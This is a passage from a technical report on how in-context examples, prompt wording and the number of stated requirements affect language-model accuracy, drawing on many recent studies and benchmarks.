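An instruction states a rule, but a system given an example has to infer the rule from one case. Suppose a manager asks for a "short, friendly" reply to a complaint and attaches a past reply as an example. The past reply shows the greeting, the length and the way the company apologises, including details the manager would never have thought to write down. However, it doesn't show which details matter. If it offers a refund, the system can't tell from that one case whether every customer should get one.

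### Examples that fit more than one rule

Suppose a user wants a system to continue sequences by doubling, and the only example is 2, 4, 8. Those numbers also fit the rule "add two, then four, then six".

| Rule | Starting from 2 | Starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Double the last number | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 5, 10, 20, 40 |
| Add two, then four, then six | 2, 4, 8, 14 | 5, 7, 11, 17 |

A fourth number, 16, would distinguish the doubling rule from the adding rule. A second sequence would also distinguish them if it started with any number except 2. Starting from x, doubling gives x, 2x, 4x and adding gives x, x + 2, x + 6, which are the same only if x = 2. Repeating 2, 4, 8 ten times wouldn't rule out either rule.

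Even with the 16, other rules fit the sequence. For any value of c, the formula 2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 + 24c, which could be any number. Most people would still choose doubling because it is simple and familiar, so the example works only with background knowledge (K in the earlier definition). The instruction "double the last number" relies much less on that knowledge.

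Models pick up unintended rules from examples. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a grid puzzle in which OpenAI's o3 had to work out how a grey template related to a coloured shape. Its rule was to delete the most frequent colour. Grey was the most frequent colour in every example, so the rule fitted them all without capturing how the template and shape were related. Such a rule can also give the right answer on a new case by coincidence.

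The choice of examples therefore matters. In *Showing versus Doing*, people moved across coloured tiles, only some of which were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those asked to teach took longer routes across safe tiles of several colours, which revealed which colours were safe. Examples copied from a company's files are usually like the efficient routes, because nobody produced them to teach a rule.

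### Early findings on wrong labels and order

Early research suggested that it mattered surprisingly little whether the examples given to a model were labeled correctly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive to six language models, including GPT-3. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

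With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still right. But even when every label was wrong, most models did much better than with no examples. Other parts of the examples mattered more than correct labels. Text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Removing the pairing of text and label eliminated most or all of the benefit. The examples seem to have shown the kind of text, the allowed answers and the layout, while the models could already judge a review.

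Random labels sometimes lowered scores by more than the average, including by nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial phrases. The study covered only tasks with a fixed choice of answers, many of them familiar, so it doesn't show that a model can do without correct labels when they follow one company's private rule.

The order of the examples also affected accuracy. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the same four film-review examples in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. Bad orders mostly made the model give one label far too often. Adding examples raised accuracy but left a large spread between orders, and a good order for one model could be useless for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. All 24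 prompts contained the same information, so completeness could not explain the differences in accuracy between them.

Example order still affects newer models, but the effect looks smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on models including GPT-5 nano. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when they reordered a set, compared with 2.3 when they replaced the examples. They could find a good order by scoring many candidates on separate questions with known answers, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another.

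### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Examples are less clearly useful for reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five open reasoning models worked solutions to problems that closely resembled the question. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one solution and by 4% to 8% with three.

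In one case, the question was about a row of 16 chairs in which nobody could have a neighbour on both sides. The worked solution came from a problem in which no two people could sit next to each other, and the model applied that stricter rule. For eight people, the stricter rule allows 9 choices of chairs, while the actual rule allows 2,907.

The paper's other main illustration is less convincing. It is a question about numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. Wang and colleagues say the example led the model to conclude wrongly that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. But that conclusion is correct if each digit appears once. The digits total 36, so the two sums can differ only by 0 or 22 if the number is divisible by 11, and a difference of 22 is impossible because four different digits would have to add up to 7. Any mistake must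 be elsewhere, such as forgetting that the last digit has to be even.

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with similar models. Five worked examples often produced very large gains.

| Model | MATH, without → with examples | AIME 2024, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 64.3% → 66.7% | 36.7% → 23.3% |
| R1-14B | 35.3% → 72.1% | 6.7% → 33.0% |
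| R1-32B | 42.3% → 79.0% | 10.0% → 43.3% |

The results without examples look suspicious, because the smallest of these three models did far better than the other two. On AIME, R1-32B's answers contained an average of 414 second thoughts, such as "Wait", per problem without examples and under three with them. The examples may have broken a repetitive loop, or prompted some working where there had been almost none, rather than taught the model any mathematics. A user whose system already works shouldn't expect gains of this size.

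Examples can also improve a score by showing the model what format to use. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models without the long reasoning stage on two sets of mathematics problems. The prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, but the usual scoring program took the last number in the output. Examples helped the models put the answer last, where the program would read it. Once the researchers corrected the program, recent models generally did as well or better without examples, although some older and weaker ones still benefited from them.

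A mathematics problem usually determines its answer, so a worked solution can suggest a method but adds no requirement. In the earlier formula, P(success) = e × ∏ pᵢ, the solution can change only e, the chance of carrying out a fully stated task. An example can raise pᵢ, the chance of guessing an unstated requirement, only if the task leaves a requirement out. Sample inputs in coding problems raised pᵢ when researchers deleted part of the description.

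### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Tests on other kinds of task broadly fit this account. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would do better. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about a person whose records conflict. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) covers text classification, and *Absurd World* (2026) tests whether models can apply the stated rules of an artificial world.

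| Task | Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing research ideas | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Comparing research ideas | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| Conflicting personal records | GPT-5.4 | 68.9% | 75.4% |
| Sorting news by topic (F1 score) | GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Applying stated rules | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 88–98% |

Three examples can't convey much about which research will succeed, and adding them made almost no difference. They helped more with the personal records, where the model has to judge which source to believe, though that result comes from a single run. In text classification, GPT-5.2's relative gain was 3.9% on detecting sarcasm and 0.9% on the more familiar task of judging whether film reviews were positive. Where the rules were already fully stated, examples lowered accuracy for nearly every model.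 Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

Examples help most when they are the only source of the rule. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out a hidden arrangement of fruit words and name the word two steps to the right. The only instruction was to complete the pattern. With 32 examples and its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy.

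### Sorting messages from economics experiments

The clearest comparison of examples with written detail is in Çelebi and Penczynski's *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026). They turned three codebooks, the manuals human annotators follow to classify text, into prompts for four models. One task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise. The other two were to rate how many steps of strategic thinking a message showed, in a voting game and in a set of coordination games. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the label two people had agreed on.

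The short prompt described the categories in about a line. The full prompt included the codebook's definitions, the background to the experiment and, for the two strategy tasks, the theory. The researchers tested each prompt with and without the codebook's examples. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with the second row calculated from the reported gains.

| Prompt | Promises (21 examples) | Voting game (13 examples) | Coordination games (5 examples) |
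|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Short, with examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full, with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

In the voting game, either the full text or the examples alone closed most of the gap, and using both added little. Çelebi and Penczynski call them partial substitutes. In the coordination games, the text helped more than the examples. A written definition can cover all six levels of a scale from 0 to 5, which is more than five examples can illustrate.

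The promise task best shows why it is hard to judge a prompt by its text. The full definitions looked much more complete than the single line, but improved accuracy by only one point, which was not statistically significant. Adding examples to the definitions improved it by another 14 points. The model could presumably recognize promises in general, but not draw the line between a promise and empty talk where these annotators did. The examples came from the annotators' own codebook, so they were well suited to showing where that line was.

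Asking the model to reason for longer did not make up for the missing detail. In the voting game, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy with the short prompt by 11.5 points.

The paper's headline figure of 82–88% agreement with the human labels is for GPT-5.4. Across all four models, agreement ranged from 68% to 88% using the full prompt with examples. The test conditions were also favourable, because the codebooks were unusually detailed and the researchers excluded messages on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify.

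### When examples contradict the instruction

If an instruction asks for British spelling and every example uses American spelling, no output can follow both. A person would probably ask which to follow, but a model may produce an answer without asking.

One contrary sentence can override an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. If "letter" was to mean "mouse", the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59%. But when a sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way followed the instruction, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. The study tested only one fairly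 old model and didn't let it reason first, so newer systems may do better.

When examples contradict the instruction, adding more of them can make the model less likely to follow it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) attributes this to the instruction having a fixed influence while the influence of the examples accumulates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the instruction makes the stated rule 100 times as likely as a rival rule, and each example is three times as probable under the rival. After n examples, the odds in favour of the rival are 3ⁿ/100, so the stated rule is still more likely after four examples (81/100), and the rival overtakes it after the fifth (243/100).

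This also helps explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' study. Unlike consistently contrary examples, random labels don't point to any particular rival rule. Min and colleagues cite later work in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification performance.

### Whether the number of examples measures completeness

The number of examples is a poor measure of how complete a specification is. In Çelebi and Penczynski's study, 13 examples added 37 points to the short prompt in the voting game, while 21 added 17 points in the promise task. Those tasks differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the count. Min and colleagues varied the count on the same tasks and found little improvement beyond eight examples. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse with three worked solutions than with one.

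A long list of examples can also leave out a whole type of case. In the test on personal records, GPT-5.4 could decline to answer, but none of its examples included a declined question. It declined only 2.6% of the questions, too few to improve its accuracy much. More examples of ordinary answers would not have shown it when to decline.

A more useful check is to think of a plausible wrong rule and see whether any example contradicts it. For the complaint reply, the wrong rule might be that every customer gets a refund. A second reply that politely refuses a refund would rule that out, while ten more that grant refunds would make the wrong rule look more likely.

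## How much results change when only the wording changes

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a system's output when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its content does not. For example, "List our ten largest customers by revenue last financial year" and "Which ten customers brought in the most revenue last financial year?" are the same request in different words. The same outputs would satisfy both, so they are equally complete. If one succeeds more often than the other, completeness cannot explain the difference. The more sensitive a system is to wording, the less useful completeness is for predicting whether its output will be right.

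### Content, wording and chance

Suppose researchers write several versions of each task, run each version many times, and score every output as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance of success on task i with wording j, and pᵢ the average of those chances across the wordings of task i. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the variation in the scores into three parts:

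Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + E[Varⱼ(pᵢⱼ)] + E[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

Here E means the average over tasks, and in the last term over wordings too. The first term is the variation from content, meaning the differences between tasks, including their difficulty and how completely the prompts specify them. The second is the variation from wording, and the third is chance variation between runs. An invented example has two tasks with two wordings each.

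| Chance of success | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Task 2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both tasks | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Content accounts for 0.0625 of this (27%), wording for 0.025 (11%) and chance for 0.14 (62%). An incomplete prompt may increase the variance from wording and chance, because the system has to fill in more missing details.

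Researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance only if they repeat each prompt or remove the randomness. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, measures the two effects separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* divides the sources of unreliability slightly differently, into ambiguous instructions, variable behaviour by the agent and randomness during the run. This report treats ambiguity as a matter of content, because resolving it changes which outputs fit the request.

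### Early findings of large effects

The first studies of prompt sensitivity reported very large effects, according to the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the characters that separate parts of a prompt, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues studied paraphrases, using 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Different paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a developer could pick a different model as the best depending on how the test phrased its instructions.

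Cao and colleagues looked at how models perform with the worst prompt wording. Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored only 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best. Scores varied slightly more across prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one (standard deviations of 0.156 and 0.133).

The gap between the best and worst prompts tends to widen as researchers try more prompts, so these figures do not measure the effect of a typical rewording. But they show that a user whose wording happens to work poorly could get results far below a benchmark score.

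### How much of the effect came from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and the form of the reply. One template specified the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "Response:".

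The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and counts the highest as the model's choice, without reading a reply. This can go wrong when the template leads the model to begin with other words, such as "I have chosen". On open-ended questions, a program that counts shared words gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the stored answer is "50 years".

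Hua and colleagues rescored the same models with an LLM judge, which compared the meaning of each reply with the stored answer. Under the usual method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had ranged from 25% (the score expected from guessing among four options) to 90%. With the judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompt templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

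The improvement did not require a language model as the judge. On the MATH benchmark, an existing program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The improvement also appeared with an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the early findings therefore probably reflect correct answers that the scoring program failed to recognise. Replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o mini made little difference on ARC-Challenge, though the wording of a judge's own prompt can matter too.

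### Steady averages can hide changing answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The human marks mostly agreed with the LLM judge's, though less closely on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. The table shows how often the answers to a question were all right or all wrong across the templates.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
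|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Chance can explain little of this, because the software always chose the highest-scoring token. The researchers took the consistent results on the other 73% as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the 73% includes questions that the model got wrong every time, so the share it reliably answered correctly was lower. The MATH figure is harder to interpret, since the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the template.

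Individual answers can change this often without moving the average much, because gains and losses cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 14% of the questions changed. If 140 questions in a test of 1,000 came out right or wrong at random under each template, the average score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues report for Gemma-2. A developer comparing models can rely on the steady average, but someone who asks a single question may still get a different answer when the wording changes.

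Sadrieh measured how much of this instability disappears when scores are averaged across questions. The method averages the gaps between the best and worst template for each question, then compares that average with the gap between the best and worst template overall. In the invented example above, the two tasks have gaps of 20 and 40 points, which average 30. The overall gap is only 10 points because wording A is better for one task and wording B for the other. The overall comparison therefore misses 1 − 10/30, or 67%, of the instability.

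Across four small models and 11 datasets, that share averaged 54%. It was about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost every question, and above 70% on some other datasets. It fell from 66% for the smallest Qwen model to 41% for the 8-billion-parameter one, but fell only slightly within the Llama family. Where the share is high, a developer cannot solve the problem by finding the best template, because no template is best for most questions.

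Hua and colleagues' concern about scoring applies to these figures too, because Sadrieh's main score measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the output and can penalise a correct answer in unexpected words. Random changes in single answers would also raise the share, even if no template were better suited to any particular question. Either way, a stable average is poor evidence that the next answer would be as good if the prompt were reworded.

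### How much variation remains in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording. They altered the prompts in eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then compared the variation between questions with the variation between versions of the same question. Wording accounted for up to half of the variance in correctness for a given model. This is an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once, so the estimate also includes variation due to chance.

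Some kinds of change mattered much more than others. The table shows the average drop from the original prompt to the worst version of each kind across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and altered spacing within the text | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 21.6 points |
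| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points | 0.0 points |

For most models, paraphrases did much less harm than typing errors. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions tidier and easier than a second human author would have. GPT-5 was run at its minimal reasoning setting, so its results may overstate its sensitivity in normal use.

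These drops are all smaller than the average drop of 22.6 points that Yang and colleagues measured when a prompt omitted a requirement. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Still, a user with a few minutes to improve a prompt will probably gain more by adding missing content than by rewording what is already there.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a stricter test based on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They wrote nine variants of each prompt and gave a model credit only if it met the requirements of all ten versions. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% under this rule, a relative drop of 18.3%.

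Only three of the nine variants were rephrasings. Three others added a requirement compatible with the original, and three changed the task or a requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

| Versions that must all succeed | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 61.6% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 48.4% |
| Original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% | 41.0% |
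| Original and three with a changed task or requirement | 88.7% | 37.8% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 27.9% |

When prompts were only rephrased, GPT-5 lost 5.5 points, or about 6% of its original score, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 21% of its original score. GPT-5's larger 18.3% drop reflects changes in content as well as wording, so it overstates the model's sensitivity to wording.

As with pass^k, requiring every version to succeed lowers the score even if all versions are equally hard. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance on each prompt, it would pass all four versions of a task 84.6% of the time and all ten versions 65.8% of the time. Its actual results were better, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular tasks. The score measures how often a group of users with similar requests would all get what they asked for, so the drop does not mean that GPT-5 was right 18.3%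 less often on an average variant.

More reasoning usually helped in Dong and colleagues' tests, particularly for GPT-5 mini, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

Open-ended work may be more sensitive to wording than tasks with a fixed answer. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's outputs are, tested five rewordings of its prompt. Mistral Large 4, the model whose scores changed most, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. Each average comes from only ten outputs, so chance may explain part of the spread. A higher novelty score also doesn't necessarily mean that a user would accept the output.

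### Separating intent from wording

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) repeated each prompt 25 times, which let them separate all three parts. They asked five Llama and Gemma models for numerical estimates on subjects such as personal finance and travel. They varied the content by changing a detail that affects the answer, such as a person's income in a tax question. To vary only the wording, they had a model translate each question through a series of languages and back into English, then checked that the meaning was the same.

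Changes in what the user wanted accounted for about 20% of the variation in the smaller Llama models' answers, and most of the rest was chance. In the larger models, the user's intent accounted for about 50%, but wording also had more effect. The smaller models were less sensitive to wording partly because their answers varied so much at random that even the question had little effect on them.

The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so a model could score well by giving the same wrong tax estimate for every phrasing. The researchers also chose questions with a wide range of plausible answers, which leave more room for chance than questions with one right answer. The shares reported in the study therefore can't be read as shares of variation in reliability, but they do show that a model can get better at recognizing what a user wants and still give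 different answers when the wording changes.

### Why the same meaning can produce different answers

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) propose a mechanism for why rewording a prompt can change a model's output. A language model converts a prompt into vectors (long lists of numbers) and revises them through a series of layers before calculating the probability of each possible next token. If two prompts with the same meaning ended up with almost identical vectors, they would produce almost identical probabilities.

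Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for the two prompts at some layer, and let g be the gradient, which shows how strongly the log probability of the correct token responds to a small change in the vector. When the vectors are close together, the difference between the two log probabilities has an approximate ceiling:

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the last term is the distance between the prompts inside the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, whereas an image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together in its middle stages. The ceiling rose even though the gradient became smaller, so the model's processing does not ensure that the two prompts receive the same probabilities.

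A high upper bound allows a difference but does not cause one, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the vectors move apart. The comparison with images is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but they did not scale the language model's vectors, which may simply get longer from layer to layer. In a more direct test, they forced the vectors for the two prompts to match at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell consistently. This supports their account, although one would expect a model's outputs to become more alike anyway when its internal states do.

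A small shift in probability matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as with the rounding differences on busy servers. That would explain why correctness changed most often on GPQA Diamond in Hua and colleagues' study, since a model is more likely to give several options similar probabilities when a question is hard. It would also explain how a minor rewording can reverse a few answers and leave most unchanged.

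Typing errors moved the vectors in Liu and Chu's models farther than changes in spacing or punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. A misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens intact. The accuracy figures from Romanou and colleagues follow the same pattern. Liu and Chu's models were small, however, with at most 4 billion parameters.

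They also found that, in most models, the template influenced the raw score of the next token more than the question did. The template may not have mattered more for the final answer, because it can affect that score just by determining whether a reply starts with "B" or "Option B". This is another reason to distrust scoring methods that look only at token probabilities.

### Rewordings that also change the content

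All these experiments depend on the reworded prompts having the same content, which is hard to guarantee. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as texts that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. Whether two sentences have the same meaning often depends on context. "We met at the club" can mean the same as "We met at the nightclub", but not if the club is a sports club. "My dog is sick" and "My chihuahua is sick" may describe the same animal, but a request for feeding advice is more complete if it names the breed.

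Some apparent effects of wording may be effects of completeness. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that results varied less when prompts used specialist terms and stated explicitly what to do. An automated tool that added such features cut the variation in results on coding tasks by up to 40.7%. A specialist term often excludes readings that an everyday word allows, so adding one may make a prompt more complete as well as better phrased.

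The same study found that prompts with higher scores had less variable results. If each result is scored pass or fail, this is partly because the variance depends on the success rate, p. The variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%.

Changing the framing of a survey question can change its meaning. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, used language models to simulate respondents to three questions from a US election survey. On gun control, the framing explained 16% of the variation in answers and the choice of model explained 6.5%, but the choice of model mattered more than the framing on the other two questions. The simulated answers had no correct value, so the study shows how much a researcher's choices can change a result, not how often a model is wrong.

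Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem in medicine. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded questions from a medical exam benchmark and warned that minor changes in phrasing could lead to harmful advice. One model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description but fluid in the lungs from a restructured version. Overall, however, changing the sentence structure lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98–99% to 94–95%, or by about four answers out of the 100 in each condition. The models tested also included GPT-3.5 and other older models.

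Some of the replacements also changed the question's meaning. The method swapped medical terms for others that a program rated as similar. In one of Alkaeed's examples, "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. A model that answers differently after such a swap may be answering a different question.

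## Why a fully specified task can still fail

A system can still make mistakes when the user states every requirement. In the earlier formula, P(success) = e × ∏ pᵢ, stating every requirement makes each pᵢ equal to 1, so P(success) equals e, the chance of carrying out a fully stated task. On several benchmarks from 2026, e is well below 1.

### Agents with full information

In AM-Bench, agents given the full version of a task succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Huang and colleagues divide these runs into four groups.

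| Result with full information | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Completed the task and broke no rule | 76.5% |
| Broke no rule but did not complete the task | 22.2% |
| Completed the task but broke a rule | 0.5% |
| Broke a rule and did not complete the task | 0.8% |

Nearly all the failures were therefore failures to complete the work. The five-minute limit explains at most one failure in six, since only 113 of the 2,880 runs timed out. Excluding those runs raises the success rate only to 79.2%.

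Each combination of task, model and harness ran three times, and 15.0% of the combinations failed every time. These account for 15.0 points of the 23.5% failure rate, or nearly two-thirds. In these cases, the task may have been too hard for the agent. The other 8.5 points came from combinations that succeeded once or twice with the same specification.

Some of the failed runs may have come close to completing the task. One task, for example, requires the agent to set directory permissions and then run a validation tool. If the agent sets the permissions correctly but skips the validation, the run counts as incomplete.

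The failure rate appears similar in Ji and colleagues' operations tasks. When the instruction named a unique target and the agent acted, about 32% of runs were not safe successes. Some of these instructions were vague about the intended action, so the rate was probably lower for fully explicit ones.

### How failures add up over many requirements

A complete specification is often long, and each requirement adds another chance to fail. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

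At 85% accuracy, a user who needs all 19 requirements met would rarely get a usable output. If each requirement has the same chance p of being met and the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all 19 is p¹⁹, which is about 5% when p is 0.85.

| Accuracy on each requirement | Chance of meeting all 19 |
|---|---|
| 98.7% (stated alone) | 78% |
| 85.0% (GPT-4o, 19 together) | 4.6% |
| 79.7% (Llama 3.3 70B, 19 together) | 1.3% |

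The first row shows that an output could miss a requirement more than a fifth of the time even if the model followed each requirement in a long list as well as when given that requirement alone. The other rows add the effect of the list itself, which made the models miss requirements they could otherwise meet.

That neglect was uneven, with accuracy falling by more than 5 points for 37.5% of the requirements. GPT-4o's accuracy on a requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, so at most 18.7% of its outputs met that requirement, and no more than that could have met the whole list. Llama's accuracy on a requirement to mention transport options fell by 63.9 points. Yang and colleagues traced a few of the drops to conflicts between requirements, but many had no obvious cause other than the number of requirements.

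Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on short texts with one to twelve rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used programs to check every rule. In this test, failures on different rules were nearly independent. The correlation between failures on two rules averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. Much of that small correlation came from shared features of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the count.

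Even if one model's results on different rules are nearly independent, multiplying an average taken across models can underestimate how often answers meet every rule. With eight rules, the 15 models met each rule 40.7% of the time on average. Raising that to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, yet 5.7% of the answers met all eight, probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. If half of the models met each rule 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would be 41%, but about 8% of answers would meet all eight rules. The calculation for Yang and colleagues' prompts has the same weakness, so its results are rough estimates.

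GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's study, met every rule in more than half of its answers until a task had seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Asking a model to plan before writing did not change the number of rules at which it fell below half. Letting it correct its answer, or choosing the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two.

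### How many rules a model can follow

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. That result is now out of date. A 2026 post by the AI software company Arize, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, reports a rerun on newer models.

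Including a particular word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. When given a single instruction, GPT-4o included the required word 98% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time, according to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). A model's limit on one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to its limit on another.

In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), every prompt asked for a short essay and set five fixed rules on length, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and avoiding exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows how often three of the five models followed every rule.

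| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

No model wrote a flawless essay with 120 or 160 rules. The success rate fell by more than it would have if longer lists had only given models more chances to break a rule. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a flawless essay 93.8% of the time with 10 rules and 24% of the time with 40. If it had followed each rule as reliably in the longer list, it would have succeeded 0.938⁴ = 77% of the time. The longer lists also contained a larger share of the easy word rules, which should have slowed the decline. Part of the fall may come from the difficulty of fitting dozens of required words into a short essay of fixed length.

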